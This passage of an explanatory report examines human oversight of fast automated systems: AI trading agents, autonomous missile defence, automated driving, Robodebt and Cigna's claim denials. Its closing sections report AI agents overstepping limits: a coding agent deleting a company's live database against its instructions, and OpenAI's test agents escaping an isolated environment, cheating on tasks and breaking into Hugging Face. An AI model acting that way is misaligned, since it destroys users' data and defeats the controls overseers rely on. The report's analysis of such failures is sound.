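Critics of speed bumps also argue about fairness, because delaying only some orders gives somebody an advantage. That dispute is about how exchanges should divide the gains from trading, and settling it would not make a faulty algorithm easier to stop.

### The Bank of England on AI trading agents

The controls described so far depend on a firm being able to set sensible limits for its own software. AI agents may make that harder if many firms' agents react to events in the same way. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this problem in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech given on 30 June at a European Central Bank conference.

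Trading firms have so far used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, Breeden said, but this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could worsen price swings when markets are under stress, especially if they drift from the goals their owners gave them. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

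Limits at each firm may not be enough. If 50 firms each have an agent that may sell up to $100 million of shares, and all 50 react to the same news, they can sell $5 billion within minutes. Every agent stays within its limit, and no firm has any reason to use its kill switch.

Breeden said the simulations could test whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. They could also test whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals. Breeden raised these as research questions and did not propose a rule in the speech. Breeden was more definite about human review, and thought it unrealistic to rely on a person being involved in everything an agent does.

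Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a possible shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Parliament's Treasury Committee had already accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected the charge in a letter that pointed to its testing of AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

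A market-wide kill switch for AI calls for caution. Existing circuit breakers cover agents' trades as well as people's. A switch that stopped only AI agents would need to recognise their orders reliably on every exchange. It could also remove buyers while prices are falling, as individual firms' pauses did in 2010, and agents that learned to expect it might create a magnet effect by rushing to trade before it triggered.

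A market-wide switch would be most useful when agents cause damage that does not show up in prices in time, for example by flooding exchanges with orders or building huge positions that later have to be sold. Regulators would then need to watch something other than prices, such as the total position of all agents in a share, which no single firm can see.

ESMA relies more on the existing rules. In its February briefing, ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor the 2017 regulation specifically mentions AI, but it expects firms to cover AI in their yearly review of their algorithms and to be able to explain how it affects trading decisions. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading, although the EU reviews that list every year.

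The Bank of England and the FCA are working with a group of experts from finance, technology and universities to examine how to govern AI agents. Breeden also said that the Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents that buy things for people. A customer who asks an agent to book a holiday may authorise several payments at once without seeing any of them, so the rules will have to specify how people give that consent and who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

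## Missile defence and automated driving

In missile defence and automated driving, waiting for a person can be more dangerous than letting the machine act. A ship's crew cannot delay an incoming missile, and a car at motorway speed travels 36 metres in the second it takes someone to look up. By contrast, a trading firm that stops faulty software usually loses only some business while it investigates. The rules for missile defence and automated driving therefore allow systems to act fast, and people exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide what a system may do and where.

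### The American exemption for fast attacks

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the US military's main policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve it again before it enters service.

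The directive waives this senior review for certain defensive weapons, provided they meet all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage;
- it selects only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets;
- it defends a base, ship or vehicle with people in it;
- it intercepts attacks that are "time-critical" or that involve too many threats at once ("saturation attacks").

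If ten missiles approach a ship at 300 metres a second and its radar detects them 25 kilometres away, they will arrive in 83 seconds. An officer who had to approve each interception would have about eight seconds per missile, even if the ship's own missiles took no time to reach their targets. Under the exemption, the crew can switch the weapon to automatic and watch it, ready to stop it.

Lawyers must still review the weapon, and engineers must test it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. These limits resemble the action envelope that a trading firm sets for its algorithms.

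The limit to materiel bars a weapon from selecting a soldier on foot but still allows it to select an aircraft with a pilot inside, because the US military's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel.

The exemption has also widened. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered weapons on board the ship or vehicle they defended. The 2023 version adds networked defence, where the weapon can be elsewhere. It also adds a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. The case for skipping senior review is much weaker for these weapons, because a delay would endanger a machine rather than a crew.

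The directive may soon change again. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that.

An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It argues that people exercise their judgement when they authorise force before a weapon is deployed, since many conventional weapons also lack continuous human oversight. This fairly describes a guided missile in flight, but relying on prior authorisation makes safety depend heavily on what people foresaw when they gave it.

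### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shooting. On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar showed it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for them. The system sent an electronic identification request, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence.

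The computer had classified the aircraft mainly by its flight path. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot crew had little information they could use to check the computer's output. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

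The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to *The Cove*, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

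The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, by which it means that the battery was cut off from headquarters. A human crew approved the shot before it was fired, so a rule requiring a person to authorise each shot would not have saved the Tornado.

Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights, each with a crew of two, pass a battery, and one in 1,000 looks like a missile, which produces ten false alarms. The enemy also fires one real missile at the battery, which would kill ten soldiers. If the battery fires at every alarm, 20 aircrew die, and if it never fires, ten soldiers die. With ten real missiles, never firing would mean 100 deaths,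 while firing every time would still mean 20. The right policy depends on how common real attacks are, which commanders can estimate before the battle but a crew can hardly work out in a minute.

The F/A-18 case shows that adding people does not necessarily help. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Agreement between several people is weak evidence if they all rely on similar radar data, much as the line-up in Detroit added little to the face match. The problem is also not limited to the Patriot software of 2003. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

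### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, set out its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants states to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and weapons that target people. For the rest, it asks for four kinds of limit:

- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature;
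- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can judge a specific attack;
- on situations, for example only where no civilians are present;
- on how people and machines interact, so that someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

A ship's gun that fires only at missiles, for a few minutes in empty waters, could probably meet these conditions however fast it fires. Meeting them would be much harder for a Patriot battery beside a busy air route. The ICRC's objection to autonomous weapons that target people does not depend on speed. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line that better technology cannot change.

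Before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, the ICRC called for states to draft binding rules within a year. The states did not agree to this, and on 21 November negotiators announced a compromise among the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the countries will "elaborate" an instrument and that a group of government experts is due to report in 2028. The countries left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

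The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia prevented formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. For now, each country mostly sets its own limits on fast defensive weapons, within the existing laws of war.

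### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Automated driving has binding international rules. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane and distance without the driver's constant attention. Such a car may drive itself only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the speed limit for these systems from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

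Under the regulation, the driver's role depends on how much time there is. If the car is approaching its motorway exit, it must prompt the driver to take over while it still has time to stop before the exit if nobody responds. If something unexpected happens, such as the start of roadworks, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves without prompting the driver first.

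The car's request for the driver to take over is called a transition demand. The car keeps driving while it warns the driver, strengthens the warning within four seconds, and stops any film playing on its built-in screen. If the driver does not take over, the car begins to stop itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately. The 2022 amendment kept the ten-second minimum, although a faster car travels much farther in that time.

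| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in simulators. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device, so short averages partly reflect how little time the experimenters allowed.

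Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people using an automated car on a simulated motorway to take control when there was no emergency. When the drivers were only watching the road, they took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When the same drivers were reading a magazine, they took between 3 and 21 seconds, with a median of 6.1. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of them but not for the slowest.

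Drivers can take over quickly from an automated system and still drive badly. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. In another simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily.

The car does not hand over control when the ten seconds run out, so a driver who needs 20 seconds will be in a car that is stopping or has stopped. These results therefore do not show that ten seconds is too short. The greater danger may be that a driver grabs the wheel after three seconds, before understanding the reason for the request. The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is belted in and awake, but the car cannot check whether the driver has understood the traffic.

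### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

Uber's test car in Tempe had no such arrangement. It was a Volvo with experimental self-driving software and a paid operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. At about 10 p.m. it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in its 2019 report.

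| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down, away from the road |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the car is travelling at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software classes her as an unknown object, then switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classes her as unknown again and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It identifies a bicycle in the car's path but holds back from braking for one second |
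| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; a warning sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The operator had full authority and working controls but was looking at a phone streaming a television show. Uber had also reduced the staff in each car from two people to one and did little to check that the remaining operator was watching. Later experiments on automation bias help explain why monitoring an automated system is hard to do well.

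Uber also slowed its software down partly because a human was supervising it. Its engineers had added the one-second delay because the software often braked for things that were not there, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. At 44 mph the car covers almost 20 metres in a second. If it had braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 15 to 20 mph. The delay made the harm worse because the operator, who was supposed to use that time to react, was not looking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

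### Bounded tasks and safe fallbacks

Directive 3000.09 and Regulation 157 both allow a machine to act faster than people can review its actions if it has a limited task and a safe fallback when it reaches the limit. A lane-keeping car's task is to drive on one type of road up to a certain speed, and its fallback is to stop. The car in Tempe had a much wider task, and its only fallback was a person.

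A safe fallback is easier to find for a car than for a weapon. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, but stopping is usually safer than driving on without control. A missile battery that holds its fire protects any friendly aircraft it has misidentified, but exposes its own crew if the target is a real missile. Because a weapon that can be stopped may still have no safe fallback, missile defence has to rely much more on choosing the right limits in advance.

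One objection is that people set these limits for the situations they expect, while accidents often come from unexpected ones. Nobody had planned for a Tornado with faulty identification equipment descending like a missile, and Uber's software could not classify a person as a pedestrian unless they were at a crossing. The Department of Defense's glossary lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a cause of failure, and the department requires a weapon that cannot keep to its limits to stop the engagement or seek operator input. This works only if the weapon can detect the problem, which the Patriot's computer could not do because the Tornado met all its criteria for a missile.

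The objection applies most strongly to limits that require a machine to recognise things, such as "only missiles", and less to limits on time, place and speed, which it can check with a clock, a map and a speedometer. Regulation 157 uses several limits of the second kind and also includes requirements in case they fail. Pedestrians are banned from the roads it covers, but a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must still avoid one who crosses in plain view.

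Designers can also make a machine act more cautiously when its classifications are uncertain. In Tempe the software reclassified Herzberg several times in four seconds, yet the car kept its speed. Each new classification also discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Slowing down at the first sign of uncertainty would have caused many needless stops, but a test programme could have accepted them.

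A missile crew cannot slow an attack in the same way, but its commanders can narrow the weapon's targeting criteria before they deploy it. The British inquiry criticised the Patriot settings for being too broad. Planners had months to compare the computer's worldwide list of missiles with Iraq's known arsenal, whereas the crew had about a minute.

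## Benefit debts and insurance denials

The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to check the computer's classification. Australian officials had more than four years to check Robodebt, an automated scheme that claimed money back from welfare recipients, and government lawyers had questioned its basic method before it started. At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors signed off on refusals to pay, and patients then had months to contest them. Both systems left people time to step in, but human review did little to protect those affected.

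### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment on compensation.

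The department had long compared the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the scheme (Glenn, 2017). Staff read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records.

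Robodebt dropped most of this work. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, described the new method in its 2023 report (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Recipients had to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of cases its staff had once investigated in a year.

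Averaging was wrong because the law based these benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In 2013 a single person on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, received A$497 a fortnight, according to Klapdor's *Raising the allowance income free area*. They could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit. They lost 50 cents of it for each dollar earned between A$62 and A$250, and 60 cents for each dollar above that.

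Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, finds no work in the other half, and claims Newstart only while out of work.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit received | None | A$497 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$73 |
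| Supposed overpayment | None | A$424 |

The worker has reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the averaged figures produce a debt of A$5,512. A 10% penalty, which the system at first added automatically in many cases, raises it to A$6,063.

The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford writes in Austaxpolicy that much the same happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Using government data, he found that at most one in ten recipients with earnings had a stable income through the year. The department's own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

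The mistake predated the software. Glenn records that in the scheme's first year, before the online system was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. A slower system, or an official assigned to every case, would have produced the same false debts if the official had to follow the same rule.

### Why objections did not stop it

Recipients had time to object but often lacked the means. The department sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left out the phone number of the team responsible, so that people would reply online. People had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. In trials in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that the system would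 average most people's income. By late January 2017 the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, also advised that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 officials briefed the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

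By January 2017 Australian newspapers were publishing many stories about false debts, and the country's main welfare body had explained the error to the minister in charge. Ministers responded by attacking critics and insisting that nothing had changed. The Ombudsman investigated, but both departments acted to deceive his office, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. This reasoning was nearly circular, because the department lacked the fortnightly income figures that would have shown many debts to be false. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

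Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. These reviewers had enough time, understood the problem and could cancel the debt under appeal. The department followed each ruling in that case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them.

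In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but officials never had the draft finalised. When a recipient challenged a debt in the Federal Court the next year, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. Amato's case followed, and the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, then advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government announced the end of the practice on 19 November 2019.

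Reviewing individual cases cannot correct a faulty rule unless someone is required to act when reviewers reject the rule itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several measures that would not slow the software. It called for first-level tribunal decisions on important points of law to be published and brought to the attention of senior officials. It also called for plain explanations of automated decisions, a clear way to challenge them, and a body with the power to audit them.

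People were exposed to the error for a long time because officials kept the scheme running, and it sent letters so fast that each extra month affected thousands more people. Even if all 100,000 of the earlier manual reviews had ended in averaged debts, more than half of the 433,000 people would have received theirs after January 2017, when the error was already public.

The government refunded the money and cancelled the debts. It paid A$112 million under a settlement in 2021, and in June 2026 Beach approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million, with the last individual payments due by July 2028. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026), although the budget package that introduced it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, which no refund can reverse.

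### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Unlike Robodebt, which removed most staff from the process, Cigna kept a doctor in it. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX. An algorithm checks whether Cigna accepts a test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it does not, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, who can refuse payment without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

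At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months.

This was formally prior approval, since a doctor had to sign each denial. The software would have held a denial until the doctor signed it, however long that took, so its speed did not force anyone to hurry. Cost was the more likely reason. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. For cheap claims, a proper review had cost more than paying the bill.

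Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient would normally need such a test to show one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor seems to have read the records and still made a poor decision.

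Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. If one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong, and 5% of the people affected appealed and won, appeals would correct 1,500 mistakes and leave 28,500. The appeal rate may be even lower across American insurers. They issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour.

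People seem to appeal more when they are still waiting for treatment. According to a congressional committee's letter that ProPublica reported in May 2023, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which mainly cover people over 65, appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong.

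Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review comes after treatment. It also rejected the claim that its doctors deny claims without examining the claims, but declined to give details. The company is right that PXDX does not stop a treatment, although the patient may have to pay for it. The published figures do not show how many of the denials were mistaken.

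Two Cigna members sued in a California federal court in 2023, arguing that the company had not given insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their legal claims and let others go ahead. The court ruled on whether the complaint was legally sufficient and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

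### What the law counts as human review

European data protection law gives people safeguards against important decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

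The same reasoning would count against a doctor who signs nearly every denial that software proposes, although EU law does not apply to Cigna's American claims. The SCHUFA test depends on how much the score influences the decision, not on how long a person spends making it. A bank clerk who always follows the score might fail the test even after studying each application for half an hour, while a clerk who decides quickly might pass if he often departs from the score.

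Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". People affected by an important decision of this kind can comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour, but the Act otherwise leaves "meaningful" largely undefined.

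The ICO's guidance on AI predates the Act but gives more detail. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against all the available information, and they need the authority and competence to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific about what a reviewer must consider. Health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. A doctor who never opens the file can hardly meet this standard. Cigna's letter to van Terheyden gave medical necessity as the reason for denial,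 which weakens a possible defense that PXDX only checks codes. The law has a large gap because state insurance rules generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

None of the three sets a minimum time for a review. California does limit how long insurers can take, normally to five business days for a request before treatment, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days for a review after treatment. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but they also give insurers a reason to keep each review short.

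### Would a minimum review time help?

A minimum time would be easy to enforce. Cigna already recorded how many PXDX cases each doctor handled each month, so a regulator could have found the 1.2-second average without judging any medical question. A five-minute minimum for denials would have forced the company to hire doctors or deny fewer claims. British ministers could introduce such a rule without a new Act, because the 2025 law lets them specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

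Requiring a few minutes of review would not remove the incentive to deny claims, however. When Cigna added a nerve test to the PXDX list, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, a five-minute review costs about $17, and a review would have to last 40 minutes to cancel out the savings. The traditional process, which included a nurse, cost a few hundred dollars per denial, according to former executives. Requiring that full process would probably lead Cigna to pay for most of these tests again. Patients who needed the tests would benefit, but other members would share the cost of unnecessary ones.

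A minimum review time also cannot make reviewers use it. A doctor could leave a claim open on the screen for five minutes while doing something else, and repeated approvals tire even careful reviewers. Detectives who had months to check a face match still arrested the wrong people. Some claims, such as accidental duplicates, take only seconds to review, and a fixed minimum would waste time on them that difficult cases need.

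More time for review would not have prevented Robodebt either. An official who spent an hour on each debt would still have divided the same annual income by the same number of fortnights. The official needed payslips to find the error and permission to depart from the formula, and somebody had to be willing to act on what the tribunal had already found to stop the scheme.

A minimum review time would work best as a presumption. A regulator could presume that nobody had reviewed a claim denied in two seconds, unless the insurer proved otherwise. A denial that took ten minutes would not be presumed to have been reviewed, and the insurer would still have to show that the doctor had opened the file, considered the patient's circumstances and been free to approve the claim.

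## Two AI agent failures of 2026, one fast and one slow

Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, while Robodebt went on for years. AI agents have already failed both quickly and slowly. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's main database with a single command. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems over several days, after weeks of warning signs.

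### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database, hosted by Railway.

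According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the deletion took one command and nine seconds. It also removed the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion. The agent's instructions warned it against running destructive commands that the user had not requested, but nothing enforced the instructions. The agent used an access key that Crane had created to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know that the key could also delete data.

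Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day reconstructing newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

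Railway did keep off-site backups for disasters such as a data centre failure. On 27 April Crane announced that the company had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

### The missing undo

Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it. Until that week, the same request sent directly by a program took effect immediately and couldn't be undone, as Railway explained (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

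Another customer had lost data this way 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes while trying to fix a fault. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The post mentions no AI agent. A person who sends the wrong command loses the data just as fast, so the main weakness was the lack of a way to undo the deletion.

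Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to direct requests, and it now delays deleting the backups too. It is also reconsidering how customers choose an access key's permissions. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives speed as one reason for the change: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." This reason has some merit, although antjanlaban presumably had time to hesitate and still chose the wrong volume.

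An undo suits this kind of failure because nobody has to predict which deletion will be a mistake. It works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a 48-hour undo period would have been long enough. But if an agent deletes an archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody opens it until Monday morning, the 48 hours have run out. Rarely used data needs a longer undo period, which uses more storage and keeps some data that its owner wanted to delete.

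Crane also wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give itself, such as a reply to a text message. That might have prevented the outage, whereas an undo would only have shortened it.

A kill switch would have been useless at PocketOS, because one command did all the damage, but it can help when an agent does harm in many small steps. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the agent deleted files at a steady pace, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of them, though few people would react that quickly.

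### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

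The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
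| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
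| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI software that sorts its security alerts picked out the attack. OpenAI made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them while responding to the break-in.

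Reuters reported that the attacker went unidentified for about a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. By OpenAI's dates, the discovery came nine days after the break-in, 12 days after the agents returned to the internet, and 55 days after the first unauthorised access in May.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days. Some reports spread the actions over two and a half days, but that was only the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

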